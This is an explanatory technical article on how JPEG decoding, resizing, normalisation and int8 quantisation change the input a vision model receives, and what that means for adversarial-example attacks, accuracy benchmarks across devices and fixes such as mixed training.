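# How preprocessing, normalisation and integer quantisation change what a vision model sees, and what this means for attacks and defences

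## What happens to an image between the file and the model?

Computer-vision models take an image and return an answer, which may be a label, boxes around the objects, a measurement or, in multimodal assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, text. The model's input is an array of numbers in a fixed form, which other software builds from the image file. That software decodes the file, sometimes converts the colours, resizes and crops the picture, rescales the pixel values and, on many phones and small devices, turns them into small integers. Engineers call this work preprocessing. Preprocessing and the model together form the pipeline.

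Most preprocessing steps throw information away, and two programs that are meant to perform the same step often return slightly different numbers. Engineers see the effect when a model is less accurate on a device than it was on the machine that trained it. Preprocessing also affects attacks. For more than a decade researchers have studied small, deliberate changes to an image that make a model get it wrong, but they have mostly tested these changes on the model alone. A real attacker usually controls only the file, so the attack goes through preprocessing before it reaches the model. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that a single preprocessing step could make standard attacks change an image about seven times as much to fool the model.

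### From the file to a small square of pixels

Before a 4032 by 3024 pixel photograph saved as a JPEG reaches ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the camera's own image processing and compression have already changed it. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) describes a model's input as the product of a sensor path and a software path.

A JPEG file stores the rounded strengths of wave patterns instead of pixels. *Know Your Library* (Beneš, Hofer and Böhme, 2022) describes how the encoder produces them. The encoder first converts red, green and blue (RGB) into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It usually stores the colour channels at a lower resolution because the eye is less sensitive to colour than to brightness. Under the most common setting, each block of two by two pixels keeps four brightness values but only one value per colour channel, so twelve numbers become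 six. The encoder then splits each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values, rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns (the discrete cosine transform), divides the strength of each pattern by a set factor and rounds the result to the nearest integer. Faint, fine patterns round to zero, and no decoder can recover them.

The decoder runs these steps in reverse and estimates the missing colour values, either by copying them or by interpolating between neighbours. The JPEG standard does not prescribe a single result, so decoders can differ. Beneš and colleagues showed that even successive versions of libjpeg, the library many programs use to open JPEG files, return different pixels from the same file.

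Many hardware decoders output YUV, another format that separates brightness from colour, and other software must convert it to RGB for a model trained on RGB. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of differences between training and deployment systems, gives the arithmetic for this conversion. A pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 80, on the usual 8-bit scale from 0 to 255, becomes (136, 99, 166) in YUV and (200, 120, 81) when converted back to RGB. Blue rises by 1 because both conversions round to whole numbers. The same pixel with blue at 81 has identical YUV values, so the two can't be distinguished after conversion. NV12, a YUV format common in hardware decoders, also makes neighbouring pixels share colour values, which lets it use 12 bits per pixel instead of RGB's 24.

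Resizing removes far more. The documentation for *resnet50* in the machine-learning library PyTorch gives a preprocessing recipe for each of two sets of weights. The recipe for the newer set resizes the picture so that its shorter side is 232 pixels, then cuts out a central square of 224 × 224. The photograph shrinks to 309 × 232, so each pixel of the small picture stands for about 170 of the original. The crop then removes the left and right margins and a thin strip at the top and bottom, which together make up 30 per cent of the resized picture. This leaves 50,176 pixels, down from 12.2 million.

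The interpolation method determines how 170 pixels become one. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies a single pixel. Bilinear interpolation averages four, weighted by distance, and bicubic interpolation fits a curved surface to sixteen. When shrinking an image, some libraries average over a wider area to avoid the false patterns known as aliasing, while others do this only on request. Suppose a library uses plain bilinear interpolation and the new pixel falls at the exact centre of four pixels, the example pixel with its red level of 200 and three neighbours at 190, 205 and 205. The new red level is their average, 200, which is also what four pixels at 200 would give.

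### From a pixel value to an integer code

Next comes normalisation, which rescales the pixel values to the range on which the model was trained. PyTorch's recipe divides each level by 255, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, with separate constants for each colour. For red the mean is 0.485 and the standard deviation 0.229:

200 / 255 = 0.784

(0.784 − 0.485) / 0.229 = 1.307

These constants are still in everyday use. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (Iglovikov, 2026) applies them in all eight of the input pipelines whose speed it compares. Normalisation alone loses practically no information, since anyone who knows the constants can undo it, but it does change the unit, so that one level of red becomes a step of 0.0171. Many systems then store the result as 16-bit floating-point numbers. Around 1.3, these numbers are about 0.001 apart, a seventeenth of a level, so no two levels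 merge.

Chips that compute only with integers need a further step, integer quantisation:

q = round(x / s) + z, clipped to the integer range

The scale s is the size of one integer step, and the zero point z is the integer that stands for the real number zero. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) set out this scheme for mobile processors. The scheme represents zero exactly because models pad the borders of their arrays with zeros, and an error there would recur along every edge. For the same reason, *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) extends any range of values that excludes zero to include it.

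For signed 8-bit integers (int8), q runs from −128 to 127. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) gives a rule for deriving the scale and zero point from the range of values they must cover. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which governs a common format for models on phones and small devices, allows only one scale and one zero point for the whole input, so the range must cover all three colours. After PyTorch's normalisation, the lowest possible value is −2.118, for a pixel with no red, and the highest is 2.640, for a pixel with full blue. Dividing the difference between them by 255 gives s = 0.01866, and the rule then gives z = −14. For the example pixel, with its red level of 200, 1.307 / 0.01866 rounds to 70, and the chip receives 70 − 14 = 56.

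The code 56 converts back to 1.306, so the error here is tiny. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) notes that the error can reach half a step in either direction, which here is slightly more than half a red level. Because the integer steps are slightly coarser than the red levels, the 256 levels share 236 codes, and red 194 and red 195 both become 51. A narrower range would make the steps finer but clip the values outside it. If the range ran only from −2 to 2, every red level from 240 upwards would receive the top code. Engineers usually leave the choice to a converter, which estimates the range from sample images. Google's LiteRT tutorial uses a hundred sample images.

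Code may also not round the way the formula does. The code in that tutorial divides by the scale, adds the zero point and casts the result to an integer type, which drops the fraction. For a red value of 201, the result before rounding is 56.97. The formula rounds this to 57, but a cast would turn it into 56, the same code as red 200.

### Attacks on a pipeline

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds that the changed input must be similar to the original by some measure of distance. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. It needs a unit and a norm, which is a rule for combining the changes to individual values into a single size. A common choice is to let no value change by more than 8 levels. That limit is 0.031 on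 a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.137 for red after PyTorch's normalisation. Under the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares, moving every value in a 224 × 224 colour picture by 8 levels is a change of 12.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. These numbers all describe the same change, so "ε = 0.03" is hard to interpret without the norm and unit.

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and look at the outputs, and NIST uses "grey-box" for partial knowledge. Preprocessing makes these labels harder to apply. An attacker who has a model's exact weights but must guess how the deployed system resizes images does not have full knowledge of that system, though research papers often call an attack computed on the bare model white-box.

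Sitawarin and colleagues use a notation that separates preprocessing from the model. Let t be the preprocessing and f the model. For an image x, the system computes f(t(x)), and the whole pipeline is written f∘t. An attacker who adds a change δ to the file needs f(t(x + δ)) to differ from f(t(x)), with δ inside the budget. Fooling f alone is a different problem, because t may alter the change, and some arrays that fool f may not correspond to any image file. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes the neural network from the classifier, which it defines as the network plus its normaliser. Files store whole-number pixel values, while the network accepts any real number, and the paper reports that rounding reduced the success rate of some attacks from 100 to 10 per cent.

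Importantly, the function t maps many inputs to the same output, which can be proved by counting. A colour photograph of 4032 × 3024 pixels has 36,578,304 values, each with 256 possible levels, while a 224 × 224 picture has 150,528 values. If the values in the small picture are also limited to 256 levels, an average of 256^36,427,776 photographs map to each small picture.

Whether a change survives resizing depends on how the old pixels are combined. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones, so resizing can be written as multiplication by a matrix M of weights. A change δ to the photograph changes the resized picture by Mδ, so the change disappears if Mδ is zero. In the four-pixel average above, every weight is a quarter. Raising one of the four red levels by 8 and lowering another by 8 leaves the result at 200. Raising all four by 8 raises the new pixel by 8, while raising only one raises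 it by 2. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore concentrate the allowed change on the pixels that most affect the result, or even build a picture whose content changes when it is shrunk.

If one of the four values rises by a single level, the average becomes 200.25. Whether this change survives depends on the software. Of the pipelines Iglovikov compared, the one built on the Pillow library outputs whole levels after resizing, which would turn 200.25 back into 200, while the one built on Kornia resizes in floating point and would keep the fraction. Iglovikov treats both pipelines as following the same recipe, but warns that matching recipes do not guarantee identical pixels.

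Cropping is the simplest case, since nothing outside the crop can affect the answer. Sitawarin and colleagues tested attacks that use only the label the system returns, with images cropped from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224. Attacks that did not allow for the crop ended up with changes 8 to 16 per cent larger, in the ℓ2 norm, than attacks that did. Spreading the changes evenly over the whole picture should make them 14 per cent larger (256/224 = 1.14), so the unaware attacks seem to have put some of their changes into pixels that the model never received.

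### Quantising the pixels and quantising the model

Quantisation can mean rounding the pixels or rounding the numbers inside the model. An ordinary JPEG or PNG has only 256 levels per channel, so even a model that computes in 32-bit floating point receives rounded pixels. The step from 1.307 to 56 rounds them a second time, on a grid chosen for the device. Quantising the model saves memory and time by replacing its weights, the numbers fixed by training, with small integers. It often does the same to the activations, the intermediate results that the model computes for each image. In the notation above, rounding the pixels is part of t, while rounding the weights and activations changes f.

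Google's tutorial shows that these choices are separate. With the default optimisation, the converter quantises only the weights. Given sample images, it also quantises the activations, but the model still accepts floating-point input so that it works with existing apps. Chips such as Google's Edge TPU require integer input, which needs additional settings. In the LiteRT specification, weights run from −127 to 127 with the zero point fixed at 0, while inputs and activations run from −128 to 127 and can have their zero point anywhere in that range.

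An "8-bit model" can therefore receive exactly the same array as the original. PyTorch's *resnet50* page for quantised models lists the same resizing, crop, mean and standard deviation as the page for the full-precision model. The border between t and f is partly a convention here, since a model with quantised activations and a floating-point input typically rounds that input as its first operation. But coarsening the pixels and quantising the model are still different changes, and testing an attack under one doesn't show how it would perform under the other.

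### Three mismatches

An attack, a test or a human check can go wrong because it uses a different image or model from the one in the running system. This happens in three places.

An attacker's copy of the pipeline can differ from the deployed one. PyTorch's older recipe for ResNet-50 resizes images to 256 pixels before cropping, while the newer one resizes them to 232. Suppose an attacker has the right weights but uses the older resize setting, computes a pattern on the 224 × 224 crop and scales it up to fit the photograph. If the deployed pipeline uses the newer setting, it shrinks the photograph more than the attacker expected, so the pattern reaches the model about 9 per cent too small and on a different pixel grid. The attack may still work, but the attacker's own test can't confirm this because it used the older setting.

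What a person sees can differ from what the model receives, even without an attacker. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) describes a model that measures the heads of unborn babies in ultrasound images. When the software squeezed each image into the required shape, the measurements were off by 49.45 mm on average, against 16.59 mm when it kept the proportions and padded the rest. The errors all went in one direction, because a head compressed along one axis fits an ellipse that is too small. A clinician looking at the original scan would have seen a head of normal shape. A milder mismatch occurs with AI assistants. Anthropic's documentation for Claude gives the example of an A4 page of 1075 × 1520 pixels, which is reduced to 924 × 1307 before the model processes it. This removes about a quarter of the pixels, while the user still sees the larger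 image. OpenAI also resizes images, by rules that depend on the model and the chosen level of detail.

The model that engineers tested can also differ from the one they ship. In full precision, PyTorch's newer ResNet-50 weights take up 97.8 MB and classify 80.858 per cent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images correctly. The 8-bit version takes up 25.0 MB and classifies 80.282 per cent correctly, a net loss of 288 images. We can't tell from this net loss how many individual answers changed, because new errors and new successes cancel out. The average accuracy is therefore little help in predicting whether a particular image will fool the shipped model.

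The preprocessing can also change between test and release while the model stays the same, because the model file often does not contain it. ExecuTorch, PyTorch's software for running models on devices, does not work out the image layout or resizing policy from the file. PyTorch's guide therefore tells developers to write down the input's shape, number format and colour channel order, and the rules for resizing, cropping and normalisation. If an app supplies blue first to a model that expects red first, the model receives the example pixel as (81, 120, 200), which is blue instead of orange-brown.

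## How much do real pipelines differ by accident?

To measure how much pipelines differ, researchers usually take one trained model, replace one of its preprocessing steps with another program's version, and count how many images the model gets right. Replacing one step typically lowers a classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point. Changing many steps at once lowers it by several points, and a programming mistake can lower it by more than twenty. Most of these measurements date from 2020 to 2023 and were made on classifiers and object detectors, which are older and smaller than the multimodal assistants of 2026.

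### Why two correct decoders disagree

A JPEG decoder multiplies the stored integers by the encoder's factors and then adds up the wave patterns to get pixels, a step called the inverse discrete cosine transform (inverse DCT). Its formula is fixed, but a decoder applies it millions of times for a single large photograph, so programmers have looked for ways to compute it with less arithmetic.

libjpeg-turbo, a faster relative of libjpeg, offers an accurate method and a fast one. Both transform the eight columns of a block and then its eight rows. For each row or column the accurate method needs 12 multiplications and 32 additions, according to the source code as AskApache reproduces it. The fast method needs 5 and 29, because it merges the other multiplications into the factors that the decoder has to apply anyway. A comment in the code of PDFium, the PDF software in Google's Chrome browser,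 gives the drawback. The decoder can store the merged factors only approximately, and the error is worst when they are small, as they are in high-quality files. Suppose it stores them to the nearest quarter. A factor of 1 merged with a multiplier of 1.387 becomes 1.5, which is 8 per cent too much, while a factor of 20 gives 27.74 and becomes 27.75.

libjpeg-turbo's documentation, in a 2014 revision, puts numbers on this. The fast method is about 5 to 15 per cent faster. For files saved at quality 85 or below, people should see little or no difference. At quality 97 the fast method loses 4 to 6 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of error, so the typical error in a pixel is 1.6 to 2 times as large. The library also has a floating-point method, whose results can vary from one machine to another.

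Decoders also handle colour differently. Version 8 of libjpeg fills in missing colour values as part of the inverse DCT, while version 6b and libjpeg-turbo do it in a separate step. In 2014 the Independent JPEG Group, which maintains libjpeg, added decimal places to its colour conversion constants and then had to remake its test images, according to *Does the JPEG Library 9-10 of IJG conform to the respective ITU/ISO Standard?*

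### What "bilinear" means

Resizing can cause larger differences, because libraries use the same name for different operations. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) compared how common libraries shrink images in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*. In a bilinear filter, the weights given to the old pixels form a triangle. When Pillow shrinks an image by a factor of eight, it widens the triangle eightfold, so every old pixel contributes. OpenCV and the then-default settings of PyTorch and TensorFlow kept the triangle at its original width, so each new pixel depended on only four old ones.

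When a white page with a black vertical line one pixel wide is shrunk by a factor of eight, the fixed filter uses only two of every eight columns. If the line lies in one of those two, a new pixel drops from 255 to about 128. Otherwise the line vanishes. Pillow's wider filter always keeps a trace of the line, darkening neighbouring pixels by a total of about 32 levels. For the 4032 × 3024 photograph, which shrinks by a factor of 13, Pillow computes each new pixel from a patch of about 26 × 26 old ones, while the fixed filter leaves almost 98 per cent of the photograph unused.

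Libraries can also differ on nearest-neighbour resizing, which only copies pixels. In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) shrank an artificial 6 × 6 pattern to 3 × 3 with Pillow and OpenCV. The libraries broke ties between equally near pixels differently, so Pillow returned an all-black image and OpenCV an all-white one. Ordinary photographs change far less because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but an attacker can construct images in which they aren't. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) constructs pairs of images that have different correct answers but that a deployed resizer turns into identical arrays.

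### Training with one pipeline and testing with others

*SysNoise* tests more than twenty vision models. Its classifiers were trained on images prepared with DALI, Nvidia's image-loading library, and its detectors on images prepared with Pillow. The benchmark then changes one thing at a time: the decoder, the resizing method (up to eleven versions), the colour conversion, the number format or a detail of how the model runs. Finally, it combines the most harmful version of each change.

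The table gives the losses for five models. The first four are classifiers, scored by the percentage of ImageNet images they get right. The fifth, Faster R-CNN, is an object detector, scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the model identifies and locates objects. For resizing, the worst case is in brackets after the average.

| Model | Original score | Decoder | Resizing | Colour | Int8 | Pooling | Combined |
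|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.39 | 0.98 | 0.75 (1.69) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.24 | 3.95 |
| MCUNet | 63.40 | 0.41 | 4.02 (9.31) | 0.20 | 0.04 | – | 9.97 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43 | 0.29 | 0.45 (0.93) | 0.17 | 0.26 | – | 2.32 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54 | 0.11 | 0.21 (1.27) | 0.97 | 0.55 | – | 3.59 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.36 | 0.02 | 1.12 (3.15) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.14 | 10.67 |

A loss of 3.95 points leaves ResNet-50 less accurate than an unchanged ResNet-34, a smaller model of the same family. MCUNet, which fits on a microcontroller with 320 KB of memory, loses the most accuracy, and a bad choice of resizer alone could account for nearly all of its combined loss. Within a family, larger models generally lose less.

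Not all of this loss comes from preprocessing. The pooling column refers to a layer that shrinks arrays inside the model. When the output size is not a whole number, some chips round it down and others round it up, so ResNet-50's first pooling layer produces an array 56 or 57 values wide. For Faster R-CNN, most of the loss comes from three details outside preprocessing: this rounding, how the model enlarges its internal arrays (1.66 points), and whether the software adds 1 when it calculates the size of a box (2.39 points). The 10.67 points are therefore a poor measure of the effect of preprocessing.

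The decoder figure also needs care. Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark was a forerunner of *SysNoise*, found that ResNet-50 scored between 77.38 and 77.41 per cent with Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg, but 78.14 with DALI. They say they trained their models with Pillow, but their DALI scores for four versions of MobileNetV2, a classifier for phones, match to two decimal places the scores that *SysNoise* lists for models trained with DALI. DALI probably scored higher because the models had been trained with it. For each of those four models, the worst resizing loss in *SysNoise* also equals the gap between the DALI score and the lowest score that Wang and colleagues obtained with Pillow's decoder and another resizer. The resizing tests therefore seem to have changed the decoder as well, so adding the decoder and resizing losses would count some errors twice.

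Int8 conversion alone lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, a net loss of 30 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. When *SysNoise* applied it on top of the other changes, accuracy fell by another 1.09 points, or 545 images. An engineer who tests each change separately would miss most of this loss. *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in four architectures quantised to between 2 and 8 bits. The quantised models were more sensitive to a change of decoder or resizer than the full-precision ones, and generally became more so as the number of bits fell. These results don't cover attacks on int8 models, in which an attacker chooses the change.

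### Five phones and one model

All these tests start from a finished image file, but *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) starts from the camera. The team mounted five phones facing a computer screen, in a room curtained against daylight. The screen showed pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, and apps on the phones photographed each picture from five angles. The team ran all the photographs through one MobileNetV2 with fixed weights and checked the answers by hand.

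The model's accuracy barely depended on the phone and stayed between 59 and 64 per cent, but the pictures it got right differed from phone to phone. Cidon and colleagues call a prediction unstable if the model is correct on at least one phone's photograph and clearly wrong on at least one other's. By this measure, 14 to 17 per cent of the pictures were unstable. The model had little confidence on most of these, whether it was right or wrong. Its answer could also change between photographs from the same phone. When one phone took two photographs of a water bottle moments apart without moving, the model labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

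To find the causes, the team took raw photographs from two of the phones and varied one step at a time:

- **Compression quality.** Saving the same photographs as JPEGs at quality 100, 85 and 50 made 7.6 per cent of them unstable, although accuracy only moved between 54.0 and 54.5 per cent.
- **File format.** Saving them as JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF made 9.66 per cent unstable.
- **Camera processing.** No phone allowed the team to swap its image processor, so they converted the raw photographs with ImageMagick and with Adobe Photoshop instead. This made 14.11 per cent unstable.

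These percentages do not add up to the total for the five phones because they come from separate comparisons on different sets of photographs. The camera figure also uses two desktop programs as a stand-in for phones, which may differ from each other more or less than the programs do. Accuracy was 54.75 per cent with ImageMagick and 49.96 per cent with Photoshop, but this gap of 4.79 points understates how many photographs were affected. Because only two versions were compared, we can calculate that about 9.5 per cent of the photographs were classified correctly only with ImageMagick, and about 4.7 per cent only with Photoshop.

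The processor and operating system had almost no effect. When the team sent identical JPEG files to five other phones, only 0.64 per cent of the predictions were unstable. Predictions from two of the phones, a Huawei and a Xiaomi, matched each other but not the rest, and a check of the pixels showed that these two had decoded the files differently. The instability disappeared with PNG files, which every correct decoder turns into the same pixels.

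These results provide a baseline for testing attacks on physical devices. If a picture fools one phone but not another, the attack may not be the cause of the difference, so testers also need to know how often unaltered pictures get different labels on the same two phones.

### Plain bugs

The differences so far arise between programs that work as intended. Mistakes cost more. Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXray*, built a tool for finding them and measured what each common one does to image classifiers on a phone:

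| Mistake | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Different resizing function | 1 to 3 |
| Red and blue swapped | 7 to 19 |
| Wrong range of values | up to 20 |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21 to 39 |

Supplying pixel values in the wrong range or channel order triggers no error message, because the array still has the right shape. These mistakes are also easy to make, because models differ in the input they take. In one popular collection of classifiers, MobileNet takes values from −1 to 1 and DenseNet takes values from 0 to 1, while VGG takes the blue channel first. Suppose an app supplies values from 0 to 1 to a model that takes −1 to 1. A red level of 200 becomes 0.784, which represents a level of about 228 on the model's scale, and black becomes 0, which represents mid-grey. The model receives a washed-out picture with half the contrast. It still recognises many objects, so a developer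 who tests a few photographs may not notice the mistake.

ML-EXray finds such mistakes by comparing the app's pipeline with one known to be correct. The developer adds a few lines of code to the app to record each step's output. The tool then runs the same images through the reference pipeline and measures the difference after every step, scaled by the range of the values. If the arrays already differ when they enter the model, the fault is in preprocessing. The tool can test for particular causes, for instance by swapping red and blue in the app's array and checking whether it then matches the reference.

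If the difference first jumps inside the model, the fault is there. In an int8 version of MobileNetV2 that gave useless answers, the jump came at the second layer and led Qiu and colleagues to a bug in the phone software's optimised code for that type of layer. The method needs a correct reference, though, and they point out that app developers often lack one, because the people who trained the model may never have written down how they prepared its images.

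### Which fixes work

Using the same preprocessing code everywhere would avoid these differences, but this may not be possible on a chip with its own decoder. *SysNoise* therefore tests mixed training, in which the training program repeatedly picks a decoder or resizer at random so that the model learns from all of them.

It worked well. A ResNet-50 trained only with Pillow's bilinear resizing scored 76.57 per cent with that resizer, 75.35 with OpenCV's bilinear and 72.09 with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour. After mixed training, the scores across six resizers ranged only from 75.79 to 76.44. The price was 0.42 points on Pillow's bilinear. Mixing decoders helped too: a model trained on Pillow's output dropped from 76.43 to 75.31 per cent with FFmpeg, while the mixed model stayed above 76.4 with all three decoders. (Wang and colleagues had found no such drop with FFmpeg, so a decoder's name alone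 may not predict its effect.)

Part of the benefit of mixed training comes from avoiding a bad choice of resizer. A model trained only with OpenCV's bilinear resizing averaged 75.99 per cent across the six resizers, close to the mixed model's 76.16 and well above the 74.46 of the model trained with Pillow's bilinear. This is probably because OpenCV's fixed filter produces jagged pictures, so the model had already trained on them. *SysNoise* does not report how well a model trained on mixed resizers performs with one that was not used in training.

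Cidon and colleagues tried a related method on two of their phones, training the model on pairs of pictures and penalising it whenever it treated the pictures in a pair differently. With matching photographs from a Samsung phone and an iPhone, instability fell to 3.91 per cent, compared with 7.22 per cent after ordinary training on the Samsung photographs. With only ten iPhone photographs per class, it was nearly as low, at 4.22 per cent. The 75 per cent reduction reported in the paper's abstract seems to be measured from the original 14 to 17 per cent. Compared with ordinary training, the reduction is 46 per cent.

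Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, is meant to make models ignore small changes, but in *SysNoise* it increased the losses from most types of change, including those from decoding and resizing. In another comparison, it reduced the standard deviation of scores across resizers from 1.07 to 0.42, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 19.2 points. Training against the worst small change an attacker can find evidently does not prepare a model for the patterned changes that a different resizer makes. Standard data augmentation, which trains a model on artificially altered pictures, helped with decoders but not with resizing.

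Test-time adaptation did worse still. *SysNoise* tested TENT, which adjusts the model during use to make its predictions more confident. With TENT, ResNet-50's accuracy loss from a changed decoder rose from 0.98 to 4.81 points, and its average loss from resizing rose from 0.75 to 4.67. *SysNoise* attributes this to the accidental changes being so small that the adaptation does more harm than they do.

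### Multimodal models and serving frameworks

These figures may not hold for current models. Larger classifiers lost less in *SysNoise*, which is encouraging, but multimodal models have preprocessing steps that those classifiers lacked. Many cut a picture into tiles and choose the number of tiles from its dimensions. If a system switches from one tile to two above a height of 448 pixels, one extra row of pixels changes the model's whole input. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) describes a way to measure this. It takes two versions of a picture that differ by one pixel in height or width and fall on opposite sides of such a boundary, and compares this pair with a pair that falls on the same side. It also runs each picture with both tilings to separate the effect of the changed pixels from that of the changed tiling.

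Another source of mismatch is the serving framework, the software a company uses to run a model for its users. The same open-weight model may run under several frameworks, each with its own code for opening images. Cameras often store a photograph sideways, with a note in the file (the EXIF orientation) that records how to turn it for display. According to OSV's security advisory *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026), versions 0.11.0 to 0.23.0 of vLLM, a widely used framework, ignored this note, so the user saw an upright picture while the model received a rotated one. The same versions mishandled some transparent PNG files. GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026) rates the problem as medium in severity and files it under "Interpretation Conflict". Neither advisory reports how much the problem affects answers. The effect can be large, since the classifiers of Qiu and colleagues lost 21 to 39 points when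 images were rotated, though a modern assistant may cope better with a sideways picture.

Smaller differences arise even when nothing is broken. vLLM handles text and images in separate steps, so it has to recreate what the model's original processor would return for both together, according to vLLM's *Multi-Modal Data Processing*. The original processor can also change. The widely used Transformers library has a slow and a fast image processor. A user on vLLM's forum quotes a warning that the fast one will become the default and that this will cause "minor differences in outputs" (*What means “using a slow image processor”?*).

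Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that Kimi models often performed differently on other companies' servers than on those of Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes them. In April 2026, Moonshot published a test suite to detect such differences. The suite includes MMMU Pro, a set of questions about images, specifically to check image preprocessing. Kimi K2.6 scores 78.8 per cent on the vision version when run on Moonshot's own service, and other providers can compare their results with this figure. But Moonshot traced a significant portion of the odd scores to wrong text-generation settings, which have nothing to do with images.

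A low score on such a test may have causes other than preprocessing, because serving software also changes the answers of models that receive only text. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found shifts large enough to alter the ranking of models, and *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) found differences between vLLM and a reference implementation even with the same number format and no random sampling. The second paper attributes these differences mainly to the order in which the software adds numbers, which affects the result because of rounding. To isolate the share that comes from image preprocessing, a tester would have to compare the arrays that enter the model, as Qiu and colleagues did on phones.

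## Do adversarial images survive rounding to whole pixel values?

Researchers usually compute attacks using real-valued pixels, but an ordinary image file stores whole levels, so an attacker has to round the result before saving it. Rounding moves a pixel value by at most half a level, far less than a change of resizer can, but it still undoes most of the successes of some well-known attacks because they search for the smallest change that works. Attacks designed to account for rounding remain almost as successful as they were before it.

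### How rounding undoes a small change

If an attack raises a pixel's red level from 200 to 200.4, rounding returns it to 200 and the change disappears. Clean values are always whole numbers, so rounding the attacked value is equivalent to rounding the change and adding it to the clean value. If every change in the image is under half a level, they all round to zero. A PNG file then holds exactly the clean image, so any model receives the same input as it would without the attack.

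Changes this small are common in research on attacks. For example, a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale has an average (root mean square) size of 0.5 / √150,528 ≈ 0.00129 per value, or 0.33 of a level.

Some individual changes are larger than average and survive rounding. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, model the overall change as pointing in a random direction, so the individual changes follow a bell curve. Under this assumption, about 13 per cent of the changes in the example exceed half a level and round to a full level, while the other 87 per cent of values return to their clean values. The rounded change is slightly larger overall than the original, at 0.36 of a level, but points in a somewhat different direction. If the model's output responds in proportion to small changes,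 and the attack chose the most effective direction, the rounded change keeps about 76 per cent of its effect. With a norm of 0.3 instead of 0.5, it keeps only about 16 per cent.

An adversarial image that keeps 76 per cent of its effect after rounding may still fail. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the point where the model's answer flips, so losing even a little of the effect can flip the answer back.

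Rounding barely affects changes of about 8 levels per value. A change of exactly 8 is already a whole number, so it stays the same, and a fractional change of similar size, such as 7.6, moves by at most half a level. The rounding errors also point in different directions and largely cancel out.

### Carlini and Wagner's repair

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had to account for rounding because their attacks needed much smaller changes than earlier ones. They noted that rounding rarely mattered for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that moves every value by the same amount, when that amount was a tenth of the scale, or 25.5 levels.

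Each attack first searches among real numbers for a small change that makes the model choose a particular wrong class, then rounds each value to the nearest level. If rounding spoils the attack, a greedy search repairs it by moving between whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time. This repair never failed for any of the attacks, and all the reported success rates are for whole-number images.

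Carlini and Wagner also made Inception v3, an image classifier, mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which moves the value by one level. An image with whole-number pixel values can therefore fool a model while staying very close to the clean image. When an attack fails after rounding, that is usually weak evidence that no other whole-number image nearby would succeed.

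### How many published attacks fail

Bu and colleagues found that few researchers had taken the same care. Of the 35 methods they analysed, 34 searched among real numbers, and 29 of these made no allowance for rounding. They also found many questions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, from users of such methods who didn't know why their adversarial examples stopped working after they saved them.

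The team then ran 20 public tools with their default settings and counted the successes before and after converting the results to whole levels. The rounding gap is the share of successful attacks that fail after this conversion. Fourteen tools had a gap, which exceeded 50 per cent for eight of them and 70 per cent for six. The table shows the success rates of eight attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs.

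| Attack | Attacker's access | Success before rounding (%) | Success after rounding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | white-box | 100 | 100 |
| GenAttack | black-box | 100 | 91 |
| L-BFGS | white-box | 100 | 77 |
| NES-PGD | black-box | 100 | 53 |
| DBA | black-box, label only | 100 | 28 |
| DeepFool | white-box | 100 | 23 |
| Bandits | black-box | 94 | 11 |
| C&W-L2 | white-box | 100 | 10 |

The tools were tested on different models, and some had to produce a particular wrong label while others could produce any wrong label, so the table does not rank the attacks. The table still shows that attacks with a 100 per cent success rate before rounding can have very different success rates once the images are saved as files with whole pixel values.

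The success rate of C&W-L2, Carlini and Wagner's own attack, falls from 100 to 10 per cent, which seems at odds with their remark that rounding would "slightly degrade" the result. One reason for the difference is that the figure in the table comes from the tool without the greedy search. Bu and colleagues obtained from Carlini a version with the search and tried it on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. This version had a significantly higher success rate after rounding, and its changes to the images were no larger.

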